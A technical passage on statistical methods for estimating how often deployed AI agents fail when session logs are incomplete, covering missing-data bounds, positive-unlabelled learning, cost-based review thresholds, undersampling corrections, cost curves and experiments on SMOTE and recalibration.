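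Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unobserved differences between applicants with and without loans suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants. The paper reports a "breakdown" level, the amount of unobserved difference at which this gap would disappear, so readers can judge whether a difference that large is realistic. Loan defaults are far more common than catastrophic failures, so these estimates rest on much more data than an operator would have.

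### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

A selection model describes how the gaps arise and estimates that process together with the failure rate. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) credits the general form, P(values) × P(gaps | values), to the economist James Heckman. A pattern-mixture model instead uses P(gaps) × P(values | gaps), so it describes stored and unstored sessions separately, as the analysis with k did.

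In a typical Heckman-style model, each session has two hidden scores, one for risk and one for storage. A session fails if its risk score is high enough, and it is stored if its storage score is high enough. The analyst assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution and estimates their correlation. A negative correlation means that riskier sessions are less likely to be stored, so the model adjusts the observed failure rate upward.

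This correction depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution, unless the analyst also has a variable that affects only storage. That is a serious weakness for rare failures, because a rate of 1 in 80,000 corresponds to a threshold more than four standard deviations from the mean, and an analyst can't confirm from 100 known failures that the curve has the right shape that far out. Analysts sometimes use such models to test MAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the test is valid only if the MNAR model is correct.

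A variable that affects storage but not failure is an *instrument*. Every group it defines must have the same failure rate, so the true rate must lie within every group's range, which narrows the bounds. Manski gives an example with three doctors whose patients are equally likely to survive. The bounds on the probability of survival from each doctor's records are 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. Only 50–60% is compatible with all three, and the first doctor's range doesn't affect this result even though it is the narrowest.

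Suppose the gaps in the worked example come from an unreliable logger, and the operator installs a backup on a random half of its servers. Each half handles 5,000,000 sessions. The half without the backup stores 80% of them, including 50 failures, so its failure rate is between 0.001% and 20.001%. The half with the backup stores 99%, including 90 failures, so its rate is between 0.0018% and 1.0018%. Because the split was random, the second range applies to both halves, apart from chance variation. The whole service therefore had at least 180 failures, close to the true 200, but the upper limit is still 100,180. This kind of instrument can't bring the upper limit on the failure rate below the smallest share of sessions missing from any group. It is also invalid if the backup changes the failure rate, for instance by slowing the agent's tools.

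Proxies can lower the upper limit much further. A proxy is an outcome related to failure, such as a refund claim, that the operator records even for unstored sessions. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds by assuming that the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often in cases with and without labels. Suppose claims and labels disagree in 320 of the 8,000,000 stored sessions, or 1 in 25,000. At the same rate, they would disagree in 80 of the unstored sessions. If customers filed 80 claims about unstored sessions, those sessions contain at most 160 failures, reached if all 80 claims are genuine and another 80 failures led to no claim. They contain none if all 80 claims are false. Adding the 100 failures in stored sessions gives a total between 100 and 260.

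The upper limit of 260 is far below 2,000,100, but it depends on claims and outcomes disagreeing at the same very low rate in stored and unstored sessions. If they disagreed ten times as often in unstored sessions, the limit would rise to 980.

### Comparing algorithms without knowing the failure rate

Even when missing labels make it impossible to determine a failure rate exactly, it may still be possible to compare two algorithms conclusively. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an algorithm already in use could be replaced by a better one. The replacement must be at least as accurate for each of two groups of people, at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. If no such replacement exists, the existing algorithm is on what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier.

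Without assuming MAR, the paper's results cover only yes-or-no outcomes. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong verdicts and fairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. Its method fills in each missing label with the existing algorithm's own verdict, which counts the algorithm as correct on those cases and makes it as hard to beat as possible. If the algorithm still isn't on the frontier, the paper shows how to build a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be.

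The same reasoning can be used to compare two monitors. Suppose they disagree about 3,000 labelled sessions, and the new monitor is right about 2,500 of them. They also disagree about 1,000 unlabelled sessions. Even if the old monitor is right about all 1,000, the new one makes 1,000 fewer errors overall.

This helps only with sessions that both monitors have judged, which excludes sessions that were never stored. The results also require every kind of session to have some chance of producing an observed failure and some chance of producing an observed harmless label. The error measure is ordinary accuracy, which favours monitors that never flag anything.

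If MAR holds and every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, Liu and colleagues can identify the frontier exactly for any measure of error. Their estimator uses inverse-probability weights with a correction like that of the doubly robust estimator. They warn that MAR may fail when the people whose decisions determine which outcomes are visible use unrecorded information, such as interviews or "unlogged history". The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, and the statistical test for the case without MAR is unfinished.

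### Learning from reported failures alone

Sometimes an operator's only labels are reports from users. A report identifies a failure, but a session without a report could be harmless or a failure that nobody reported. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. It is an extreme case of MNAR, since harmless sessions never receive a label. A developer who treats every unreported session as harmless will train the detector to overlook unreported failures.

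Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a correction in 2008. Let S be 1 if someone reported the session. They assume that only failures get reports, and that every failure has the same chance c of getting one. Then

P(S=1 | X) = c × P(Y=1 | X), and therefore P(Y=1 | X) = P(S=1 | X) / c

A developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict reports and divide its output by c, the share of failures that users report. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the sessions, so the developer can flag the riskiest ones without knowing c, but needs c to estimate the number of failures. Five reports imply 50 failures if users report 10% of them and 200 if users report 2.5%, and the developer can't tell from the reports which rate is right. Even if c were known to be exactly 10%, chance variation in a count of five would give a 95% interval of about 16 to 117 failures.

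Elkan and Noto's main method estimates c by averaging the classifier's scores on reported sessions held out from training. This works if the features separate failures from harmless sessions perfectly. If the features of a typical failure imply only a 40% probability of failure, the estimate of c will be 40% of the true value, and the estimated failure count will be 2.5 times the true number.

The assumption that all failures are equally likely to be reported is also doubtful for severe ones. A firm will complain if an agent wipes its database, but a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it to later harm. Suppose users report 20% of wrongful deletions and 1% of harmful medical answers. Four reports of deletions and one of a medical answer would then imply 20 + 100 = 120 failures. A detector trained on those five reports would mostly learn to find deletions,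 though 100 of the 120 failures are medical answers.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to be useful?

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of unanswered survey questions in 1954. Manski recounts that by 1977 Cochran had downplayed the idea because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The objection is even stronger for rare failures, since an operator can do very little with a range like "between 100 and 2,000,100". If someone needs a single number, Manski suggests the midpoint of the range, which minimizes the largest possible squared bias and is about a million failures in this example.

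Manski replies to such objections that a wide range accurately describes what the data show, and that a precise estimate may get its precision from an assumption nobody has justified. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. In the example, the log alone leaves a range two million failures wide, and assuming MAR reduces it to a single estimate of 125. The 95% interval around that estimate, 114 to 136, does not show how much the assumption contributed.

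Defenders of MAR can point to a case in which it worked. In late 1990, a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, a government survey asked people whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know". Molenberghs and colleagues compare several estimates of the share who would turn out and vote yes:

| Method | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 69.4% to 90.4% |
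| Nine models of the missing answers | 74.1% to 89.2% |
| MAR | 89.2% |
| Complete answers only | 92.8% |
| Actual result | 88.5% |

They take this as evidence that MAR is a sensible main analysis. The bounds also contained the result and excluded the estimate based on complete answers alone. But only the vote showed that MAR was nearly right, and an operator has no equivalent for its unstored sessions. Undecided survey respondents also don't obviously resemble agents that crash their own loggers.

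Manski's argument is a good reason to publish the bounds next to any estimate, but an operator still needs a narrower range to act on. The upper limit is implausible because two million catastrophes would have led to lawsuits, cancelled contracts and news stories. The operator can use that knowledge to justify an explicit assumption, for example that customers complain about at least 1% of catastrophic failures. If the unstored sessions led to three complaints, then, ignoring chance variation, they contained at most about 300 failures. Anyone who doubts the 1% can substitute another figure.

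Better records also help, but Manski cautions in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that richer data ease the dilemma without entirely removing it. If the operator stored 98% of its sessions instead of 80%, the upper limit would fall to about 2%, which is still a thousand times the true failure rate. To bring the limit within ten times the true rate, the operator would have to store all but about 1 in every 5,500 sessions.

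## Costs and decision thresholds for rare failures

An operator that knows how many failures its log contains still has to decide which sessions to review, and both reviews and missed failures cost money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Following this rule can mean treating a case as bad when it is probably fine. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

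### From four costs to one threshold

There are two possible actions and two possible truths, so the operator needs four costs. Suppose a review costs $10, a missed failure costs $1,000,000, and a review of a failed session averts the whole loss:

| | Harmless session | Failed session |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Review it | $10 | $10 |

Write C(action, truth) for the entries and p for the probability that a session is a failure. Reviewing is worthwhile if

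(1 − p) × [C(review, harmless) − C(leave, harmless)] ≤ p × [C(leave, failed) − C(review, failed)]

The left side is the expected waste from a needless review, and the right side is the expected saving from a useful one. If A is the first bracket and B the second, the two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = A / (A + B)

Here A is $10 and B is $999,990, so a session is worth reviewing when its failure probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. Both brackets must be positive; otherwise, one action is always at least as good as the other.

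The 8,000,000 stored sessions in the worked example contain 100 failures, or 1 in 80,000, which is just above the threshold. Reviewing all of them would cost $80 million and avert $100 million in losses, for a net gain of $20 million. But if the $1 million estimate for the cost of a miss is ten times too high, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000, and the same reviews avert only $10 million in losses, for a net loss of $70 million.

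The operator can do better by using its monitor. The 10,000 flagged sessions fail at a rate of 0.6%, and the others at about 1 in 200,000:

| Loss from one miss | Threshold | Net saving from reviewing flagged sessions | Net saving from reviewing all stored sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $5.9 million | −$70 million |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $59.9 million | $20 million |
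| $10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $599.9 million | $920 million |

Reviewing only the flagged sessions is the best of these policies if a miss costs between about $1,700 and $2 million. A monitor that separates risky sessions from safe ones therefore makes the decision much less sensitive to the cost estimate. The upper end of that range depends on the failure rate among unflagged sessions, which the operator can learn only by sampling them.

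All four costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises the cost matrix supplied with a well-known German loan dataset. The matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's money is unchanged in both cases. The mistake doesn't change which loans the bank should refuse here, but it distorts the totals. In Elkan's comparison, two scenarios that differ by 8 units of money differ by only 6 under the matrix. An operator comparing the yearly cost of two review policies could make the same error.

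### What a review averts

Assuming that a review averts the whole loss is optimistic for deployment logs, because people usually read them afterwards. Reading a transcript on Friday won't restore a database that an agent wiped on Monday. If a review averts only a share r of the loss, the threshold becomes $10 / (r × loss). With r at 10%, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, ten times higher than if a review averted the whole loss. Overlooking some failures during review also lowers r.

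Discovering one failure can lead to a fix that prevents dozens of later ones. The first example of a new kind of failure is then worth far more than the tenth, and a loss matrix that assigns values to each session separately can't represent this difference.

Review teams also have limited time. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes independent decisions from those that share a fixed quota. A team that can read only 10,000 sessions a month has a fixed quota and should read the 10,000 riskiest. If all failures are equally harmful, the team can choose those sessions without knowing how harmful a failure is, but whoever sets the team's size needs at least a rough estimate of that harm.

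### Building costs into a detector

The simplest method is to train the detector on the data as they are and flag every session whose predicted probability exceeds p*. Elkan recommends this for standard learning methods. If the cost estimate changes, the operator only has to move the threshold.

The method needs accurate probabilities around 1 in 100,000, which are very hard to check. Among a million sessions with that predicted probability, the expected number of failures is 10. If the operator labels all million and finds exactly 10, the 95% interval for the true rate still runs from about half the predicted rate to nearly double it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a variant that only needs the detector to rank sessions correctly. It tries different thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. With few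 known failures, though, that threshold depends on how the detector ranks two or three of them.

Another method is to weight each session in the training data by how bad it would be to misclassify it. In the example, one failure then counts as much as 99,999 harmless sessions. This creates a serious risk of overfitting, because the algorithm can reduce its training error more by memorising the quirks of a single failure than by correctly classifying tens of thousands of harmless sessions.

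When the costs are unknown, a common default, which Ling and Sheng also mention, is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. This amounts to flagging every session that is riskier than average. With 1 failure in 80,000 sessions, the default implies that a miss costs about 80,000 times as much as a needless review, or $800,000 if a review costs $10. If failures became ten times rarer, the implied cost of a miss would rise to $8 million, even though each failure did the same damage.

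The remaining method is resampling, which changes the mix of training examples. Many classifiers flag a case when its probability exceeds 50%. To make a cutoff p₀ in the retrained model correspond to p* in the original data, Elkan multiplies the number of harmless examples by

[p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

With p₀ = 50% and p* = 1 in 100,000, the factor is 1/99,999, which leaves only 80 of the 7,999,900 harmless sessions. Duplicating the failures instead would keep all the data but encourage overfitting. Ling and Sheng describe a compromise called Costing, which draws many small samples of this kind, trains a model on each and combines the models.

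The choice between resampling, moving the decision threshold and adjusting the costs may matter less than it seems. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) found that all three produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, so none offered a better set of trade-offs between the two.

### Correcting the scores after undersampling

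Developers also discard harmless sessions, a practice called undersampling, simply because training on millions of transcripts is expensive. The resulting model sees failures too often and overstates their probability. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the correction. If the developer keeps every failure and a random share β of the harmless sessions, a session with true failure probability p should get the score

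s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Solving for p gives

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

Suppose the developer keeps all 100 failures and 1% of the harmless sessions, and the model gives a new session a score of 0.2%. Then

p = (0.01 × 0.002) / (0.01 × 0.002 + 0.998) ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 50,000. The expected loss is $20, so a $10 review is worthwhile. Without the correction, the expected loss would appear to be $2,000. An operator that applied the 1 in 100,000 threshold directly to the raw scores would review sessions with true probabilities as low as 1 in 10 million.

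For logistic regression, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give an equivalent correction. It subtracts the following amount from the model's intercept:

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the training data. In the example, the amount is ln(100), or about 4.6.

The base rate has to come from outside the undersampled data, and it may differ between stored and unstored sessions. In the worked example, it is 1 in 80,000 for stored sessions and 1 in 20,000 for unstored ones. If a monitor calibrated on stored sessions also runs live on unstored ones, and failures look the same in both groups, its probabilities for the unstored sessions are about four times too low. An unstored session that it rates at 1 in 200,000 has an actual risk of about 1 in 50,000 and deserves attention.

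Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assume that the chance of keeping a session depends only on whether it is harmless. The 9,940 harmless sessions that reviewers read in the worked example violate this assumption because the monitor had flagged them all, so no single β describes that sample. The correction also fails for SMOTE, which creates artificial failures by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) explains that SMOTE changes what failures look like as well as how common they are.

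An alternative is to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Platt scaling, a popular version, uses a logistic curve. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2025) shows that Platt scaling may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated a model trained on the full data. Otherwise, the paper recommends a more flexible curve.

### Why failures matter more than sessions

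Most sessions in a log of eight million add almost nothing to what a detector can learn about rare failures. King and Zeng explain that in logistic regression, each session contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its failure probability. When failures are rare, this quantity is tiny for most sessions. It tends to be larger for sessions that failed, if the model has some predictive power.

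Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the variance of the fitted coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of failures, not the number of sessions. An operator therefore needs four times as many failures to halve the standard error. An operator with 100 failures in 8,000,000 sessions would need 400 failures, or 32,000,000 sessions at the same failure rate.

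Suppose half of the 100 failures involved a file-deletion tool, compared with 10% of harmless sessions. The odds of failure are then nine times higher when an agent uses the tool. The uncertainty of that ratio depends on which sessions the analyst keeps:

| Failures kept | Harmless sessions kept | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,999,900 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5.8 to 14.0 |
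| 100 | 500 | 5.5 to 14.7 |
| 50 | 7,999,900 | 5.2 to 15.7 |

Losing half the failures harms the estimates more than discarding 99.99% of the harmless sessions. King and Zeng advise that researchers will seldom want more than two to five harmless cases per failure when data are costly to collect. Wang finds that discarding harmless cases need not reduce precision in large samples, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the failures. Duplicating the failures adds no information and can make the estimates less precise.

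Testing still requires harmless sessions. The example monitor wrongly flags 0.12% of them, so testing it on 1,000 would produce about one false alarm, far too few to measure the rate reliably.

King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression also underestimates the probability of rare events when the data contain few failures. In a simple special case, the bias in the intercept is roughly −0.5 divided by the number of failures. The predicted probabilities are then about 0.5% too low with 100 failures and 10% too low with five. This bias is small compared with the random error, but it pushes sessions below the review threshold. King and Zeng provide a correction.

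These results assume that the known failures are representative, but known failures often aren't. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the general population, because the patients also differ in their willingness to seek care. A developer who takes failures from complaints and harmless sessions from general traffic makes the same mistake, and the detector will partly learn to recognise customers who complain. One remedy is to compare real failures with complaints that turned out to be unfounded, but the result then applies only to the kinds of customers who complain.

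Research on rare events mostly concerns events much more common than the failures in the stored sessions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) puts all events with frequencies from 0 to 1% in its rarest category. An event with a frequency of 1% is 800 times as common as one of these failures.

### When losses differ and only some are recorded

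Ling and Sheng note that work on cost-sensitive learning usually takes the costs as given. But an agent that deletes a scratch folder does far less damage than one that deletes a hospital's records. Elkan illustrates varying costs with card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, x dollars, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Working out the threshold from these figures, the bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

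(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The threshold is 15% for a $100 payment and 2% for a $10,000 payment. The bank knows the payment amount before it decides, but an operator has to predict how much damage a session might have done, and then review the session if probability × predicted loss exceeds $10.

The data for that prediction come only from failures that someone found. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, point out that cases with known costs aren't representative and that costs and probabilities are generally related.

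Suppose the 60 failures that the monitor caught caused an average loss of $200,000, and the 40 it missed caused an average loss of $2.2 million. The average over all 100 is still $1,000,000. Reviewing the unflagged sessions would cost $79.9 million. An operator relying on the recorded losses would estimate that the review would avert only 40 × $200,000 = $8 million and would decide against it, even though it would actually avert 40 × $2.2 million = $88 million, which is more than it would cost.

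Zadrozny and Elkan correct for this selection with a Heckman-style model, which did well against an earlier method on data from a 1998 data-mining contest. Without an instrument, such models rely on the assumption that losses or their logarithms are normally distributed, which is unlikely for catastrophic failures.

### When the worst case has not happened yet

A few enormous losses can account for most of the total damage. If 999 in 1,000 failures cost $10,000 and the remaining one costs $1 billion, the average loss is about $1.01 million and the right threshold is close to 1 in 100,000. But a log with 100 failures has a 90% chance of containing no billion-dollar case. The operator would then estimate the average loss at $10,000 and set the threshold at 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. If the log did contain one such case, the estimate would rise to about $10 million and the threshold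 would fall to 1 in a million, which is 10 times too low. Measuring the known losses more precisely wouldn't correct either error.

A power-law distribution of losses has no finite average if losses above ten times any given size are at least a tenth as common as losses above that size. Real losses have some ceiling, but the calculated average can depend heavily on where the analyst puts that ceiling. The evidence for it has to come from outside the log, for example from how much money an agent can move or how many patients' records it can change.

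### Whose losses count

The operator pays for reviews, while customers or strangers may suffer most of the damage. If a contract limits the operator's liability to $50,000 for a failure that costs a customer $1,000,000, the operator's own threshold is 1 in 5,000. Counting the customer's full loss brings it back to 1 in 100,000.

Reviews also have costs that don't appear in the operator's accounts. If a customer would pay $90 to stop a stranger from reading a private session, the full cost of a review is $100, and the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000. The operator can't use statistics to decide which of these losses it should count.

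Flores and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem in medicine, a disagreement over when to recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. One historical standard sets the threshold at a 1.66% risk of cancer, and the US Preventive Services Task Force sets it at 3%. The 1.66% threshold implies that failing to treat someone who will get cancer is 59 times as bad as treating someone who won't, and the 3% threshold implies 32 times. These thresholds differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the liability cap above changed the threshold by a factor of 20.

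### Choosing a monitor when the costs are uncertain

Cost curves show which monitor is best over a whole range of costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, developed them because a single score can't reveal the circumstances in which one classifier beats another. The horizontal axis combines the base rate p with the costs A and B from the threshold formula:

x = pB / (pB + (1 − p)A)

The vertical axis shows the expected cost, scaled so that the worst possible result is 1:

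y = miss rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

A monitor with a fixed threshold appears on the plot as a straight line. The example monitor's line rises from 0.12% on the left to 40% on the right. Reviewing nothing gives a line from 0 to 1, and reviewing everything gives a line from 1 to 0. The monitor's line is the lowest of the three between x = 0.2% and x = 71%. At a base rate of 1 in 80,000, this corresponds to the same range of losses as before, $1,700 to $2 million. Managers who agree that the loss is in that range can choose the monitor over the other two options without agreeing on an exact figure.

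A monitor with an adjustable threshold has one line for each threshold, and its cost curve is the lower edge of those lines. This curve assumes that the operator always picks the best threshold. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) considers the Brier curve more realistic because it uses the thresholds that the model's probabilities imply.

Cost curves assume that the miss rate is known, that it stays the same when the base rate changes, and that every failure has the same cost. It may be impossible to estimate the miss rate from an incomplete log.

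Many researchers prefer a single number, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random harmless session. David Hand objected in 2009 that AUC in effect averages over different costs of missed failures and false alarms, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUC therefore weights these costs differently for each model. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every model.

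The distribution still has to give enough weight to the thresholds that apply to catastrophic failures. Hand's original default, a Beta(2,2) distribution, puts only about 3 parts in 10 billion of its weight on thresholds below 1 in 100,000. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, weights all thresholds equally, so it puts 1 part in 100,000 there. Either weighting could rank two monitors almost entirely by their performance at thresholds that would never apply to catastrophic failures.

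Flores and colleagues instead average over a limited range of plausible thresholds. Their bounded Brier score moves any prediction outside the range to the nearest end before calculating the error, then subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have after the same step. They tested it on breast cancer predictions, using thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded score (0.000545, compared with 0.000662).

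When the range of thresholds covers several orders of magnitude, weighting it evenly favors the higher thresholds. For thresholds between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, 91% of the weight falls above 1 in 100,000, where a miss costs less than $1,000,000. The paper's bounded log loss avoids this by giving each factor of ten about the same weight. Both methods require someone to choose the range, and both assume that the operator treats the model's scores as probabilities and that the base rate is the same in training and deployment.

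Decision curves, which come from medicine, plot the net benefit of a detector at each threshold t:

net benefit = (detected failures / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, reviewing the flagged sessions has a net benefit equal to averting 59.9 failures at no cost, compared with 20 for reviewing every session. Decision curves and cost curves both let readers apply their own costs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares the two. Unlike decision curves, cost curves were meant for classifiers in general. Decision curves require a known miss rate and treat every detected failure as equally valuable.

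Minimax rules don't require a probability distribution over costs. The simplest version minimises the worst possible cost, which here means using the ordinary threshold with the largest loss anyone considers possible. Minimax regret, which is less extreme, compares each policy with the best available one for each possible loss and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

If a miss could cost anything from $100,000 to $10 million, reviewing only the flagged sessions could turn out up to $320 million worse than the best choice for the true cost, and reviewing everything up to $76 million worse. Reviewing everything is therefore the better of the two under minimax regret. Reviewing the flagged sessions and a random 81% of the rest would reduce the maximum shortfall to about $61 million.

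These results assume that the failure rates are known, and they depend heavily on the assumed maximum loss of $10 million. If the maximum loss were below about $3.9 million, reviewing only the flagged sessions would have a smaller maximum regret than reviewing everything. A log that doesn't yet contain the worst failure can't show whether the maximum loss is above or below that figure.

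## Controlled experiments on rebalanced data and hidden labels

An operator that corrects its failure count for missing data cannot check the result, because it doesn't have the true count. Researchers can test such corrections on data in which they know every outcome. They hide some of the labels, for example, or discard most of the harmless cases, then apply a correction and compare the estimate with the true value.

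Such experiments have two limits. Researchers choose how the gaps arise, so they learn only how well a correction works for gaps of that kind. They also need a label for every case, which makes very rare outcomes impractical to study. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a data set with 100 failures would need ten million labels. The experiments below therefore use medical records, financial data and public benchmarks, in which the outcome of interest is hundreds to tens of thousands of times more common.

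### How SMOTE creates artificial failures

A learning algorithm that minimises its total number of errors can do well by ignoring a rare class, such as failures. Developers often respond by rebalancing the training data, usually until both classes are the same size. They can remove examples of the common class (undersampling), duplicate failures (oversampling), or create artificial failures with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper that introduced SMOTE.

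SMOTE takes a known failure xᵢ, finds its five nearest neighbours among the other failures, picks one of them, xⱼ, at random, and places a new example somewhere on the line between the two:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Suppose an agent deleted 40 files in a ten-minute session and 100 files in a twenty-minute session, and both were failures. With λ = 0.5, SMOTE adds a fifteen-minute session with 70 deleted files and labels it a failure.

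That example is plausible because the two failures are of the same kind. If one agent deleted files and another leaked a password, the midpoint between them may be a harmless or impossible session. With only 60 known failures, the five nearest neighbours could easily include failures of other kinds. SMOTE also only creates examples that lie between known failures, so it cannot supply examples of a kind of failure that nobody has found yet.

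People mostly use SMOTE on data with much milder imbalance. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, found that SMOTE was the most widely adopted synthetic-data method and calls an imbalance severe when the rarer outcome makes up less than 5% of cases. An outcome that makes up 5% of cases is 5,000 times as common as a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

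### What rebalancing does to probabilities

In an influential 2022 paper, van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared logistic regression models trained with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or no correction. According to Intharah and colleagues' summary, all three methods made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome, and none increased the AUC. Rebalancing improved the trade-off between recall and specificity, but only as much as moving the decision threshold did. In 2025, Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to other learning algorithms. Models trained without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated as the rebalanced models, and recalibration couldn't always correct the rebalanced ones.

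Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on data from real patients. They assembled ten clinical data sets from 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as undiagnosed diabetes, death from sepsis and low blood sugar in intensive care. The rarer outcome made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. They trained several kinds of model, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, first on the original data and then on data rebalanced to equal class sizes. They kept the test data at its original proportions.

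Rebalancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. But rebalancing typically raised the Brier score, for which lower is better, by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of participants, undersampling left the AUC of a boosted-tree model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, compared with 0.038 for predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

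Much of this damage is predictable. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of the rare outcome by the ratio of non-cases to cases, so the model's log-odds should come out too high by the logarithm of that ratio. Andersen and colleagues report each model's calibration intercept, which is negative when a model overestimates risk. After undersampling, the intercepts are close to what this calculation predicts:

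| Outcome and model | Share of cases | Predicted intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 |

In these four models, the developers could have removed most of the error by subtracting a known constant, as King and Zeng's correction does. The calculation doesn't always work. For weekly episodes of low blood sugar, it predicts an intercept of −2.24, but the measured value for boosted trees was −1.02.

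Resampling can also make a model rank cases less accurately, which adjusting its predictions by a constant cannot correct. SMOTE reduced the AUC of an automated modelling tool for undiagnosed diabetes from 0.84 to 0.73. In a data set with fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, undersampling reduced the AUC of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65, and SMOTE reduced it to 0.62. An operator with 100 known failures would have similarly few positive cases. The predicted probabilities in the cardiovascular data set are hard to interpret, however, because something other than resampling must have distorted them. Even the model trained on the original data had a Brier score of 0.201, which is worse than the score of about 0.03 from predicting the average risk for everyone.

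### How much of the damage can recalibration repair?

Liu compared the same three methods on five public data sets, using random forests and boosted trees. The main measure was the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into ten bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of cases in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Averaged over all data sets and both kinds of model, the results were:

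| Training method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Undersampling raised the calibration error most on the most imbalanced data set, from 0.008 to 0.395. That data set has 2,417 cases, of which 34 are positive, or about 70 negative cases for every positive one. A model that predicted 50% for every case would have an error of about 0.49 on this data set.

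Liu attributes most of this increase to the tiny training set, since undersampling left only about 50 cases. A control model trained on a different balanced sample of about 50 cases had almost the same error, 0.397. Because both samples were balanced, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of having little data from the effect of changing the base rate. A sample of 50 cases at the original ratio would be a better control, but it would contain only 0.7 positive cases on average.

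In Liu's experiments, recalibration with Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained on the original data. On the data set with 34 positive cases, it reduced the error from 0.019 to 0.004. Liu concludes that recalibration also repairs the damage from undersampling, but only SMOTE models were recalibrated. The formula that corrects undersampled scores did not help the SMOTE models. For boosted trees, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.096.

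Recalibration requires labelled cases that the model has not trained on. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for this. An operator who did the same with 100 known failures would have 70 left for training and 30 for fitting the calibration curve.

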